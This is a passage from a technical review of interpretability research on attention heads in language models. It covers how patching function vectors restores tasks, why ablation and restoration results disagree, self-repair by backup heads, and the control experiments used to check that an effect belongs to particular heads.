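The way these results were obtained favors the method. In a model with 32 layers, the search covers 2,048 combinations of layer, factor and number of heads. Da Silva and colleagues scored each combination on only 50 word pairs and kept the best, so some of the top scores will be partly luck. Leaving out the floor raises the scores further. The failures are therefore more informative than the successes, because even a wide search found no setting that worked.

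The search also found cases where a few heads were not enough. In Mistral 7B v0.3, the capital-city vector had no effect until it included 128 heads, an eighth of the total, and accuracy kept rising up to 512 heads, or half the total. A study that stopped at 20 heads would have reported near-zero recovery for this model and task.

### Transfer between prompt formats

*Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) tested whether function vectors represent a task independently of how the prompt presents it. Function vectors work on many open-ended prompts that look different, which might suggest that they do. The test covered seven relations, such as antonym and cause-effect, each in three formats: open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in another language (French or Spanish), and multiple-choice questions in English. It used two Llama 3.1 models and two Qwen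 2.5 models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters.

They compared vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. Function vectors for the same relation were nearly at right angles when one came from open-ended questions and the other from multiple-choice questions. Vectors for different relations had a mean similarity of 0.90 in Llama 3.1 70B when they came from the same type of question. The question type therefore influenced the vector's direction more than the relation did.

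Opiełka and colleagues then searched for heads that do represent the relation independently of format. For each head, they computed how similar its outputs were for every pair of prompts, and correlated this similarity with whether the two prompts shared a relation. The heads with the highest correlations form what they call concept vectors. Depending on the model, only zero to four of the top 20 heads by this measure were also among the top 20 function vector heads.

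To compare the two kinds of vector, they used prompts that mix examples of antonyms and of translation into French. Given "salty" after such examples, Llama 3.1 70B normally continues with a French translation and assigns "sweet" a probability of only 2%. They extracted antonym vectors from each format, added them to the model, and recorded which tokens gained the most probability.

| Source of the antonym vector | Largest gains with the function vector | Largest gain with the concept vector |
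|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, English | "sweet", +56 points | "sweet", +49 points |
| Open-ended, French | Beginnings of French words for "sweet", +31 and +27 points | "sweet", +54 points |
| Multiple choice | An opening bracket, +53 points | "sweet", +35 points |

The function vector from multiple-choice prompts mainly reproduced their format, in which each answer starts with a bracket. On an accuracy test, this would count as a failure to restore the antonym task, even though the vector strongly affected the output.

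Concept vector heads are a poor choice for a restoring experiment, because concept vectors had almost no effect on prompts without examples. They could only strengthen a relation that the prompt already contained. The researchers also patched activations from open-ended prompts into multiple-choice prompts, and this again identified the function vector heads, not the concept vector heads. So the function vector heads affect the answer in different formats, but their outputs vary with the format.

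These results limit how far we can extend the finding that lexical task heads carry interchangeable signals for instructions and examples. None of the instruction templates Yang and colleagues list has lettered answer options. Their experiments show transfer between two ways of specifying a task, but the answers have the same form in both.

### Selecting heads separately for each task

Todd and colleagues used one set of heads for all tasks. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Head Selection for Injecting ICL-Derived Task Embeddings*, instead fitted a separate selection for each task. They first averaged every head's output at the last token over 50 prompts with ten examples each. On a prompt without examples, they then replaced the output o of each head with a mixture of o and its average t:

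o ← (1 − α) o + α t

Each head has its own α between 0 and 1. Gradient descent adjusts all the α values together so the model answers training prompts correctly. The researchers then measured accuracy on separate test prompts. The table gives mean accuracies for Llama-3.1-8B on 57 tasks from the original function vector collection. In the last column, the floor is the accuracy without examples and the ceiling is the accuracy with ten examples.

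| Condition | Accuracy | Recovery fraction |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 9.9% | 0% |
| Function vector | 33.2% | 35% |
| Task vector | 59.1% | 74% |
| Ten examples | 76.8% | 100% |
| Fitted head selection | 90.0% | 120% |

A recovery of 120% means the model did better with the patched heads than with the examples that supplied their outputs. The selection of heads can add something the examples lack, because the researchers fitted it to the correct answers. Recovery therefore measures how much performance the heads' average outputs can support when the heads are selected well, but not how much of the model's normal performance with examples passes through those heads.

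The selected heads also make up about half of the model's 1,024. For most heads, α ended up close to 0 or 1, and the selected heads were those above 0.5. When Park and colleagues fully patched only these heads, accuracy was 88.9%. When they patched only the other half, accuracy fell to 3.7%, below the 9.9% without any patching. The averages came from the same prompts in both cases, so also patching the wrong heads can cancel some of the benefit of patching the right ones.

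They then kept the averages from one task but used the heads selected for another. For translation into French, the task's own selection gave 81.2%, and the selections for German and Spanish gave 80.7% and 80.0%, but the selection for naming a musician's instrument gave only 34.0%. The difference was larger when the model had to pick the one adjective from a list of five words. That task's own selection gave 94.3%, but the selection for picking the verb from a list of three gave 3.3%. Heads that help with one task can therefore be almost useless for another, even when they receive the right averages.

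Function vectors did even worse on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, where the function vector lowered accuracy from 18.0% to 1.1%. The fitted selection instead raised accuracy to 38.8%, slightly above the 36.5% reached with ten examples. The function vector's drop may have more to do with the answer format than with reasoning, since these vectors carry so much information about format.

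### Function vectors from single prompts

The vectors so far are averages over many prompts, which hide differences between good and bad prompts. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, extracted a separate function vector v from each prompt and scored it by

Acc_max(v) = max over ℓ and α of Acc(ℓ, α, v)

where Acc(ℓ, α, v) is the accuracy on prompts without examples after adding α times v at layer ℓ. This score gives each vector its own best layer and scaling factor. If one vector is simply half as long as another, doubling α makes up the difference, so the score mainly reflects a vector's direction. It can't detect the kind of failure that Yang and colleagues describe, in which the right signal is too weak.

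To find out how individual examples contribute, they restricted attention so that the last token could draw only on the query and one example, i. This gave a separate vector vᵢ for each example. They then approximated the vector for the whole prompt as a weighted sum:

v ≈ w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

They fitted one weight per position across a batch of prompts. In Gemma 2 2B, the weighted sums were close to the real vectors, with a mean cosine similarity of at least 0.925. Adding the sums to prompts without examples also recovered most of the accuracy that the real vectors recovered. Each example therefore supplies its own partial description of the task, and the heads roughly add these descriptions together.

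When most examples in a prompt fitted two tasks, such as changing a verb's tense or copying it unchanged, the function vector heads attended more to the examples that fitted only one. In one test, three of the ten examples were unambiguous. These three received 61% of the attention the heads gave to examples in the normal model, but 32% when the researchers prevented examples from drawing on each other. The model seems to use earlier examples to identify which later ones are informative.

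The researchers also tested whether this shift in attention improves the vectors. They switched the influence of the other examples on and off separately for where the heads attend (their queries and keys) and for what the heads copy (their values), then compared the accuracy of the vectors from the four combinations. The change in where the heads attend usually helped more, and more consistently, than the change in what they copied. Recovery can therefore differ between two prompts for the same task in the same model because one set of examples identifies the task more clearly, and averaging over prompts mixes the good vectors with the bad ones.

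### Why recovery varies so much

The evidence is clearest for the layer, the scaling factor and the number of heads, because researchers have varied these settings directly. Tuning the scaling factor and the number of heads raised the share of model-task pairs that reached half of five-example accuracy from 47% to 76%. The layer can matter just as much. Davidson and colleagues attribute the poor results of the base Llama-3.1-8B model largely to their rule of intervening a third of the way through. Choosing the best layer for each model raised accuracies, although the overall pattern stayed the same. About a quarter of the pairs in the larger study stayed below half of five-example accuracy even at their best settings, so settings can't explain every poor result.

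Missed heads probably account for much of the rest. Their effect can look like a difference between tasks, as it does for English-to-French translation. Todd and colleagues found low accuracy on this task in GPT-NeoX and Llama 2 70B, and Da Silva and colleagues found that translation out of English was hard to restore in many models. Their results improved with 64 or 128 heads, while translation into English needed only a few. Yet the selection that Park and colleagues fitted for English-to-French reached 81.2%. At least in Llama-3.1-8B, then, patching heads can restore the task, and a low figure from a small set mostly reflects the choice of heads. It is unclear why translation out of English needs more heads, but the patched signal may have to change the language of the answer as well as specify the task.

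Other tasks may be hard for the model however it receives the task information. When the task was to pick the alphabetically last of five words, the fitted selection reached only 39.0%, compared with 84.8% for the alphabetically first. Dividing by the model's accuracy with a full prompt, rather than by 100%, partly corrects for this. The choice matters for the 10% figure from Yang and colleagues. If the model doesn't know who made an obscure product, no task signal will produce the answer, and dividing by 100% would count that failure against the heads.

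Differences in general ability between models explain less of the variation in recovery. Llama 2 70B recovered more than GPT-J, and Davidson and colleagues found smaller gains in models with one billion parameters. But Da Silva and colleagues tested 36 models and found almost no pattern in which ones responded to function vectors. Depth, number of heads, vocabulary size and the other architectural features they compared didn't explain the differences. Further training of a base model tended to improve results with function vectors and worsen them with task vectors. A model can therefore be good at a task without responding well to a particular method of restoring its performance.

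Yang and colleagues favour the explanation that other parts of the model also carry the task information, which is plausible but harder to test. It fits the finding that lexical task heads and function vector heads are mostly different, and that vectors from instructions and from examples often work better together. But the doubled-vector experiment shows that a gain from combining two signals can come entirely from greater strength. A better test would use a task on which lexical task heads recover little, and compare patching both types of head with patching the lexical task heads alone at their best scaling factor. If patching both recovers much more, the function vector heads add something that amplifying the lexical task heads cannot.

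## What removing heads costs, and how backup heads change the figure

Removing a set of heads often lowers task performance less than we would expect from the results of restoring them, partly because other components change their outputs when a head is missing.

### Function vector heads and induction heads

Function vector heads can restore much of a model's performance on prompts without examples, so we might expect the model to do much worse when they are removed. Yin and Steinhardt tested this and compared them with induction heads, which many researchers had credited with the model's ability to learn from examples. Induction heads attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. To measure how strongly each head does this, Yin and Steinhardt gave each model 50 random tokens followed by the same 50 tokens again. A head's induction score is the share of its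 attention during the repetition that goes to the token that followed the current one the first time.

They then removed up to 20% of the heads, in order of each score, from models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They replaced each removed head's output with its average over the task dataset and measured accuracy on prompts with ten examples. Removing function vector heads lowered accuracy the most, followed by induction heads and then random heads. The gap between the effects of removing function vector heads and induction heads narrowed as they removed more heads.

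That narrowing could occur because a larger set of induction heads contains more function vector heads. When Yin and Steinhardt excluded from each set the top 2% of heads by the other score, removing the remaining induction heads reduced performance about as much as removing random heads in models with more than a billion parameters. Removing the remaining function vector heads still reduced performance substantially. The difference grew with model size, and in the smallest model, removing either type had similar effects.

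Exclusion shows that the larger models can do without most induction heads as long as they keep their best function vector heads. It does not show which role matters in heads that rank in the top 2% on both scores, because neither set includes those heads.

The ranking also depends on the measure of performance. Earlier evidence for induction heads came from the token-loss difference, which is how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. By this measure, removing induction heads hurt performance more than removing function vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, although the gap between the two effects shrank as models grew.

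### Removing task recognition or task learning

A fall in accuracy doesn't show which ability the model has lost. For classification tasks, such as labelling film reviews "positive" or "negative", *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (Yang, Cho and Inoue, 2025) distinguishes between failing to recognise that the answer must be one of the labels and choosing the wrong label.

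They scored each head's contribution to task recognition and task learning. The model computes logits by comparing its final vector with a stored vector for each token, and the labels' stored vectors span a small subspace. A head's task recognition score is the length of the part of its output that lies in this subspace. Its task learning score is how much its output raises the right label's logit relative to the other labels' logits, divided by its task recognition score.

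The experiment removed the top 3% of heads by each score from Llama 3 8B (about 30 of 1,024) and averaged the results over seven datasets.

| Heads removed | Share of answers that are valid labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Task recognition | Falls from nearly 100% to about 20% | Falls drastically |
| Task learning | Falls by about 10% | Falls by about 30% |

Without the task recognition heads, about 20% of the model's answers were valid labels, so its accuracy was at most about 20%, half of what it would get by guessing among the labels.

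How much removing a head hurts performance also depends on what the prompt contains. When the researchers scrambled the letters of the example texts, the examples still showed the labels but not how to assign them. Removing the task learning heads then made almost no difference, while removing the task recognition heads was as harmful as before. When they replaced the labels with arbitrary tokens such as "0" and "1", removing the original task recognition heads had little effect.

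Yang, Cho and Inoue found that removing induction heads did about as much damage as removing task recognition heads, which seems to contradict Yin and Steinhardt. But they did not exclude overlapping heads, and their induction heads also ranked high for task recognition. They also defined induction heads by how strongly a head attends to the labels in the examples. The answer in classification is always one of those labels, so such heads may matter more in classification than in a task like naming antonyms.

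### Heads chosen on symbolic prompts

Removing heads can also test whether those found on one kind of prompt matter on another. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, selected heads using strings of letters, then removed them while the model answered questions in English.

Each symbolic prompt contains 200 letters, all B or C, followed by 50 As and a request for one of two answers, such as "yes" or "no". Neither answer is correct. The researchers measured how much the logit difference between the answers changed when the number of Bs rose from 50 to 150. They then searched for a small set of heads for which zeroing the outputs shrinks this change and patching in average outputs from prompts with the other count reproduces it.

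Each English prompt contains 16 reports about which of two states something is in, such as open or closed, and a question about whether more reports support one state than the other. Half the reports are negative ("the item is not closed"), and each state's name appears eight times, so the model can't succeed by counting words. Pythia-410M answered 77.2% of the questions correctly, 27.2 points better than guessing. Li and colleagues zeroed eight of its 384 heads at the last token.

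| How they chose the eight heads | Fall in accuracy | Share of the 27.2 points lost |
|---|---|---|
| On other English reports | 15.2 points | 56% |
| On symbolic yes/no prompts | 8.2 points | 30% |
| At random from the same layers | 0.8 points | 3% |

In an expanded version of the experiment, removing the heads chosen on symbolic prompts lowered performance by 7.4 points in Pythia-410M, 8.6 in Pythia-1B and 4.9 in GPT-2. So heads found without any English text affect answers in English. But both kinds of prompt require a "yes" or "no" answer, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that the shared heads may help produce that answer rather than weigh the evidence.

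Their search also had to trade off how much of the change a set of heads reproduced when restored against how much was eliminated when the set was removed. For three of the four ways of ordering the letters, its sets reproduced 8 to 11 percentage points more of the change than sets from a simpler ranking, but removing them eliminated 2 to 5 points less.

### Why restoring and removing disagree

In the two imaginary circuits with heads A and B, restoring and removing gave opposite results. The table shows the numbers for those circuits and for a third in which each head contributes half. Performance is 1 when the model does the task and 0 when it doesn't.

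| How the heads combine | Gain from restoring A | Loss from removing A | Difference (loss minus gain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| The model needs both | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Each contributes half | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that the last column is an interaction, of the same kind as the product term in VanderWeele's linear model. Let Y(h, r) be the model's performance, where h is 1 if the head has its informative output and r is 1 if the rest of the model runs on the informative prompt. Then

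loss from removing = Y(1,1) − Y(0,1)

gain from restoring = Y(1,0) − Y(0,0)

interaction = Y(1,1) − Y(0,1) − Y(1,0) + Y(0,0)

In a transformer, information can always travel around a head through the residual stream, so there is always a "rest of the model" for the head to interact with. The size of the interaction has an upper limit:

|interaction| ≤ (change in the head's output) × (change in the rest) × (maximum curvature)

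The changes are the differences between the informative and uninformative prompts, measured as vector lengths. The curvature measures how far the later computation departs from linearity. If that computation is linear over the relevant range, the interaction is zero and the two experiments give the same result.

Restoring and removing heads should therefore give the most similar results when the two prompts are similar. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues scored every head in GPT-2 small both ways and compared the rankings. For subject-verb agreement, where the prompts differ only in whether one noun is singular or plural, the rank correlation was 0.996. For the Mary-and-John sentences, it was 0.919 when the other prompt swapped the names, but 0.509 when that prompt used three unrelated names. With unrelated names in GPT-2 medium, the correlation was only 0.15. A bare prompt such as "Japan:"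 differs a lot from a full instruction, so the capital-city experiment could easily produce large interactions.

Removing the task learning heads lowered accuracy by about 30%, but adding their outputs to prompts without examples helped much less than adding those of the task recognition heads, which raised accuracy to the level reached with examples. The task learning heads behave as if they depend on the task recognition heads, because choosing between labels is of little use until the model has recognised what the labels are.

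Yin and Steinhardt's results may include another case. Removing function vector heads hurt accuracy in all 12 models, and adding the function vector to shuffled prompts recovered most of the accuracy in most models, but not in Pythia 2.8B. The function vector heads in that model may depend on other heads, or the researchers may have added the vector at a poor place for that model, since they added it a third of the way through every model.

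### Self-repair

Removing heads can also reduce performance only slightly because the model compensates for their loss. Wang and colleagues discovered this self-repair in the Mary-and-John task, when they removed the three name movers and the backup name movers took over.

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how much backup heads mask the effect of removing the name movers. Removing the three name movers lowered GPT-2 small's logit difference by 0.28 from 2.57, or 11%. Removing them together with the eight backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' separate effects. A researcher who removed only the name movers would conclude that they account for about a tenth of the model's performance.

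McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) reported that ablating a layer can trigger self-repair in later layers, which they called the Hydra effect.

Self-repair also occurs on ordinary text. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured it for individual heads in Pythia-1B on a million tokens of the model's training data. They started from a head's direct effect, which is the amount that its own output adds to the right token's logit. If nothing else changed, removing the head would lower the logit by exactly this amount, so

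self-repair = direct effect lost − actual fall in the logit

If a head adds 1.0 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.4, the rest of the model has made up the other 0.6, which is called self-repair. Rushing and Nanda resampled each head's output and averaged the self-repair over the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was largest. They found self-repair for many heads in later layers, but it was incomplete, so removing these heads still caused a small but noticeable loss.

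Backup heads are only part of the explanation. *Copy Suppression* (2023) examined the negative heads in GPT-2 small, which lower the score of a name that earlier heads are already promoting. Removing the name movers leaves these heads less to suppress, and two of them accounted for 39% of the self-repair that followed. Suppose the name movers add 3 to the logit difference and the negative heads subtract 1 in response. Removing the name movers then lowers the logit difference by only 2, even though no other head has replaced them.

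The normalising step can also contribute, because it rescales the residual stream to a standard size. If removing a head makes the stream smaller, the rescaling enlarges everything that remains. A small drop in performance after removal can therefore mean that another head supplies the missing information, that a head that counteracted the removed one has stopped doing so, or that the remaining signals have grown.

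### Finding backup heads

A dormant backup has no effect when a researcher removes it from the intact model, which makes it look the same as a head that does nothing. Gong and colleagues prove that scores based only on such single-head measurements can fail to tell the two apart. Their method instead measures each candidate head u twice, with the primary heads S present and with S removed:

score(u) = effect of removing u when S is absent − effect of removing u when S is present

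The effect here is the size of the change in the model's output distribution. A backup head scores high because it has an effect only after S is removed. A head that has the same effect whether or not S is removed scores zero.

When S was the three name movers, the method ranked a known backup above another head chosen at random 94% of the time. The best method that used only the intact model did so 67% of the time (chance is 50%). Gong and colleagues then replaced the name movers with other sets of three heads whose removal disturbed the model about as much, and the 94% fell to about 40%. The method therefore depends on which heads are removed, not just on how much their removal disturbs the model.

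To check that the selected heads carry out the repair, they removed the name movers again but froze those heads at their normal outputs. The logit difference fell sharply. The method needs only two extra runs per candidate for each prompt, but the researcher must know the primary heads in advance. It would suit a follow-up to a restoring experiment. If lexical task heads restored a task but removing them barely reduced performance, the researcher could use them as S and search for the heads that replace them.

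### Pinning downstream components

Freezing also offers a way to measure the primary heads themselves. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) defines the necessity of a set of heads as the loss from removing them, and its sufficiency as the gain from restoring them. It explains the problem with necessity through a standard example from philosophy, in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's rock breaks it just before Billy's arrives. If Suzy hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle, so her throw seems to have made no difference. Her throw becomes necessary again if we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle.

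In a language model, the equivalent is to pin components that come after the removed heads:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and record the outputs of its heads.
2. Choose the heads to remove and some later heads to pin.
3. Run the model on the original prompt again. Overwrite the removed heads with their values from a prompt that has a different answer, and overwrite the pinned heads with their recorded values.
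4. Measure the fall in the logit difference.
5. Repeat with other random choices of pinned heads and average the results, since researchers rarely know in advance which heads are backups.

In GPT-2 small, pinning reversed the order of the two groups of heads on the Mary-and-John task.

| Heads removed | Necessity with nothing pinned | Necessity averaged over pinned sets |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 0.14 | 1.16 |
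| Backup name movers | 0.74 | 0.60 |

The name movers' score rose about eightfold because the pinned backups could no longer replace them. The backups' score changed little and was well above zero in both columns, so these heads also contribute when the name movers are intact.

The right figure for how much performance the model would lose without the name movers is 0.14, because backup heads compensate when they are removed. The 1.16 figure is closer to how much the name movers contribute in normal operation.

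Pinning can also hide part of a head's effect, because a pinned head keeps the value it computed while the removed head was still working. The S-inhibition heads, for example, affect the answer mostly by shifting the name movers' attention away from the wrong name. If we removed the S-inhibition heads but pinned the name movers, the name movers would still copy the right name, and the S-inhibition heads would look almost irrelevant. A pinned figure is therefore easiest to interpret for heads that act directly on the output.

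### Learning which sets to remove

There are too many possible sets of heads to test them all, so Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues train a selection method to propose sets whose joint removal has a large effect. Each head has a score that starts at zero. At each step, the method adds random noise to the scores, takes the k heads with the highest totals, and removes them together. It then adjusts the scores by gradient descent to favour heads whose removal increases the loss.

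The number of heads removed together, k, shrinks during training, from 142 to 7 in Llama-3.1-8B. A large set is likely to contain both a head and its backup, so the effect of removing the pair becomes visible. Smaller sets then help separate the heads that matter from those that happened to be drawn with them. The final ranking sums the gradients from the whole run, with a cap on each step's contribution.

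They compared this ranking with others on five tasks in three models, using a removal score that averages over set sizes and gives more weight to small sets. A score of 1 means that removing the top heads does as much damage as patching all the heads.

| Ranking method | Mean removal score |
|---|---|
| Trained on sets, tuned for each task | 0.67 |
| Trained on sets, one setting per model | 0.65 |
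| Exact removal of one head at a time | 0.64 |
| EAP-IG | 0.51 |

The last two methods rank heads by signed effect, so heads that work against the right answer come last. Training on sets was slightly better on average than measuring heads one at a time. The advantage was clearer in Llama-3.1-8B, where training was also faster, taking about 15 minutes on the slowest task compared with 97 minutes for exact removal. Self-repair can thus badly distort a particular group's score without harming the overall ranking much.

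Pinning did not generally improve the selection. Pinning all eligible heads during training lowered the removal score in all three models. The removal score is measured with the remaining heads responding normally, so training with pinned heads optimises for a different quantity. Drawing large sets also catches many backup heads without pinning.

### Head groups with nearly additive effects

Interactions between heads can be smaller than in the Mary-and-John task. Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, studied contextual entrainment, models' tendency to repeat tokens from earlier in the prompt even when those tokens don't answer the question. In "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is", the first sentence makes the model more likely to answer "Tokyo". Removing the heads responsible for this tendency improves performance.

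They searched Llama-3.1-8B for such heads using 19 relations, such as a country's capital or an object's colour, grouped into four families. They formed three non-overlapping groups of heads. The first came from a search over all relations, the second contained further heads from a search within a family, and the third contained further heads from a search on a single relation. They zeroed the groups separately and in every combination, and measured how much the right answer's logit rose relative to the distracting answer's. The figures below come from a regression they fitted to the results.

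| Heads removed | Gain in logit difference |
|---|---|
| Shared by all relations | 2.49 |
| Further heads for the family | 0.73 |
| Further heads for the relation | 0.89 |
| Sum of the three separate gains | 4.11 |
| All three groups together | 5.12 |

Zheng and Shi conclude that the effects are approximately additive. A regression that gives each group one fixed effect explained 57.2% of the variance in the gains. Including every interaction raised this only to 57.8%, and the improvements were similarly small in Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. But the joint gain is 25% larger than the sum of the separate gains. This barely changes the explained variance because most of the variation between cases is unrelated to interactions.

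The additive regression nevertheless predicts the joint gain well, because it estimates each group's effect as an average over all combinations of the other groups. For the shared heads this average is 2.94, compared with 2.49 when they are the only heads removed. The three averages add up to 5.10, almost exactly the joint gain.

The effects of removing whole groups can add up even if the effects of removing the heads inside them don't. The search adjusted all heads jointly, so a head and its backup may well have ended up in the same group. The shared group shows some sign of this. Removing its top 20 heads recovered 21% of the margin lost to the distracting sentence, removing the top 40 recovered 72%, and removing the top 80 recovered 146%. The second 20 heads added more than twice as much as the first 20, despite ranking lower. If the effects were additive and the ranking reflected their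 size, the second 20 would have added less than the first.

The 146% figure also depends on zeroing the heads' outputs. In a separate test on 100 prompts, Zheng and Shi instead replaced the same 80 heads' outputs at the answer position with their values from prompts without the distracting sentence, which recovered 60%. Part of the difference could come from zeroing the heads at every position rather than only at the answer position, but zeroing also removes outputs unrelated to the distraction.

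### When single-head effects can be summed

For two heads, the loss from removing both is

joint loss = loss from removing A + loss from removing B + interaction between A and B

With more heads, every subset of two or more can have its own interaction term. The 26 heads of the Mary-and-John circuit have about 67 million such subsets. But we can tell whether the interactions matter without measuring each one. We remove all the heads together to measure the joint loss, then subtract the sum of the single-head losses to get the total of all the interactions.

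Replacing the outputs of some heads can reduce the logit difference more than replacing the outputs of all of them. When Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues replaced the outputs of all 144 heads in GPT-2 small with values from prompts with three unrelated names, the logit difference fell by 3.68. When they replaced only the 26 heads of the circuit, it fell by about 4.7. This is probably because some of the remaining heads still favour the repeated name, which is the wrong answer, and replacing their outputs too removes that effect.

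Summing the effects of removing individual heads is safe if the later computation responds linearly to the removals. The limit on the interaction suggests this is likely when the replacement values are close to the original ones, as with paired prompts that differ in one detail, and no removed head is a backup for another or supplies its input. A method's success on compiled models is weak evidence that it can safely ignore interactions. In one collection, 99 of 129 such models showed no measurable interaction between any component and the rest of the model, because the compiler stores each variable in a separate part of the residual stream.

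Summing heads' direct contributions to the logit difference can help compare sets of heads even when the sums give the wrong size of effect. Li and colleagues did this for 500 sampled sets per letter ordering, and the sums correlated at 0.84 to 0.92 with the effect of zeroing the sets. But when they built up sets from pools of eight heads, adding a head lowered the combined removal and recovery score in 17% to 31% of cases, which a sum of positive contributions cannot predict.

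When heads interact, we can still divide their joint loss in performance among them by averaging each head's effect over the cases in which the others are present or absent, as the additive regression does for groups. If either of two heads is enough for the task, removing one has no effect while the other is present, but eliminates all of the performance once the other is gone. Each head's average effect is therefore half of the joint loss.

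## Controls that show whether the effect belongs to these heads and this task

Suppose that removing ten heads lowers a model's accuracy on questions about capital cities from 80% to 30%. Removing any other ten heads might have done the same, or the model might need these ten for every task. Researchers test such possibilities by repeating the experiment and changing one part at a time, such as which heads they remove or which task they measure.

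| What the researcher changes | Explanation that the control can rule out |
|---|---|
| The heads, to random ones | Any heads would have this effect |
| The patched activations, to another task's | Any typical output from these heads would raise accuracy |
| The heads, to another task's | Any heads that matter for some task would have this effect |
| The task used for the measurement | These heads matter for every task |
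| The wording or content of the prompts | The effect depends on the prompts used to find the heads |

These controls assume that the intervention reaches the intended heads, but a programming error can prevent this. GPT-2 joins the outputs of a layer's heads into one long vector, then mixes them by multiplying that vector by a matrix. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) describes existing code that zeroed a head-sized slice after this mixing, which removed part of every head's contribution. Across GPT-2 small's 144 heads, the effects measured with this code had a correlation of 0.057 with those from correct ablation, and the two methods had no heads in common in their top fives.

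### Random heads

With the error corrected, Huang looked for heads that help GPT-2 small copy a word. Each prompt contains four words, then the first three again, and the model must supply the fourth. Huang zeroed each head separately on 100 prompts, chose the five with the largest effects, and measured them on 100 new prompts. Removing one of the five lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average, which cuts its probability by about a third. The average effect was 0.029 for 1,000 random sets of five heads, and 0.051 for another 1,000 random sets with the same number of heads from each layer as the chosen set.

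To turn this comparison into a p-value, we count the random sets that do at least as well as the chosen one:

p = (k + 1) / (N + 1)

where N is the number of random sets and k the number that match or exceed the chosen set. No random set matched Huang's five heads, so p = 1/1001, or about 0.001. But Huang averaged the effects of removing heads one at a time, both for the chosen heads and for the random sets. The comparison therefore says nothing about what happens when all five are missing, which can be quite different if the model has backup heads.

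Control heads should come from the same layers as the chosen heads because some layers are more sensitive to changes than others. In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Xu (2026) chose heads by where they attend and replaced their outputs with averages in three models that use about one billion parameters per token. Xu compared each result with its own ten random sets of heads from the same layers. The table gives some of the changes in accuracy, in percentage points.

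| Task and model | Chosen heads | Random heads, same layers (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Later year, Pythia 1B | −69 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| Mary and John, OLMoE 1B-7B | −18 | −0.5 ± 5.1 |
| Next item in a sequence, Pythia 1B | −38 | −21.0 ± 29.5 |
| Next item in a sequence, OLMo 1B | −81 | −57.5 ± 18.1 |

The largest fall, 81 points, is weaker evidence than the 18-point fall because it is only 1.3 standard deviations beyond the random average, compared with 3.4. The heads behind the 81-point fall are concentrated in OLMo's first layer, where removing almost any five heads does great damage. This control therefore can't easily show that the chosen heads are special when they are in the earliest layers, though it can show that a large effect there is unremarkable.

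Random heads from the right layer may be a poor match if most of them do nothing on the prompts being tested. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) describes a stricter control for heads that copy names in Mary-and-John sentences. Each control head comes from the same layer as the head it stands in for and resembles it on six measures, including how much it attends to each name, how large its output is, and how strongly that output favours the repeated name. The chosen set had an effect of 1.092 on new names and sentence templates, while 200 matched sets had effects between −0.023 and 0.056. This rules out the explanation that any heads with similar attention and output would have the same effect.

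When the pool includes MLP blocks, the control also has to match the type of component. In Llama 3.2 3B, MLP blocks are only 4% of the components, so a random set of 17 would contain fewer than one on average. Comparing it with a circuit of 14 MLP blocks and three heads would mostly compare MLP blocks with heads. Li and Subramani therefore draw a random set C with the same number of components of each type as the circuit S, but from outside it. They zero each set in turn and compute

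necessity = (accuracy without C − accuracy without S) / accuracy of the intact model

If a model's accuracy is 80% when intact, 60% without the random set and 20% without the circuit, necessity is (60 − 20) / 80 = 50%. Removing the circuit lowers accuracy by 75% relative to the intact model, but removing the random set causes a third of that loss.

They applied this to five models with two to four billion parameters and six tasks: two-digit addition, Boolean logic, the Mary-and-John task, multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, and an easy and a hard set of science exam questions. They defined a task's circuit as the components that ranked in the top 10% for at least half of the prompts. Mean necessity was 56% for circuits found with EAP-IG and 11% for those found with RelP.

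A control of the same size from outside the circuit isn't always possible. Gemma 2 2B has 26 MLP blocks, and its EAP-IG circuit for addition consists of about 24 of them. Only about two remain for the control, so part of the circuit's measured necessity may come from the difference in size.

### Activations from another task

In a restoring experiment, we can keep the same heads and change what we patch into them. If averages from capital-city prompts raise accuracy on "Japan:", averages from currency prompts should not. Yang and colleagues tried averages from related tasks and did not get the same effect, which rules out the explanation that the heads merely make the model give a short factual answer about the country.

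A good comparison task uses the same inputs and answer format as the original task, and differs only in the relation between input and answer. If the formats differ, averages from the comparison task's prompts, such as multiple-choice prompts, could fail only because of their format.

The other task's averages aren't a neutral baseline, because a currency signal can push the model towards "yen" and lower its accuracy on capitals below that of the unpatched prompt. Subtracting that lowered accuracy from the accuracy with the capitals averages would then overstate the recovery. It is safer to report both recovery fractions against the same floor, and to add a third for averages over a mixture of tasks, which don't signal any particular task.

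### Heads from another task

Random heads are an easy comparison to beat, because most heads do little on any given prompt. It is harder for a task's own heads to do more damage than heads found for a different task. We can arrange the results in a grid, where Δ(A,B) is the fall in accuracy on task A after removing the heads found for task B. Li and Subramani define the specificity gap of task A as

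gap(A) = Δ(A,A) − mean of Δ(A,B) over all other tasks B

The gap is zero if a task's own circuit does no more damage to it than the other tasks' circuits do.

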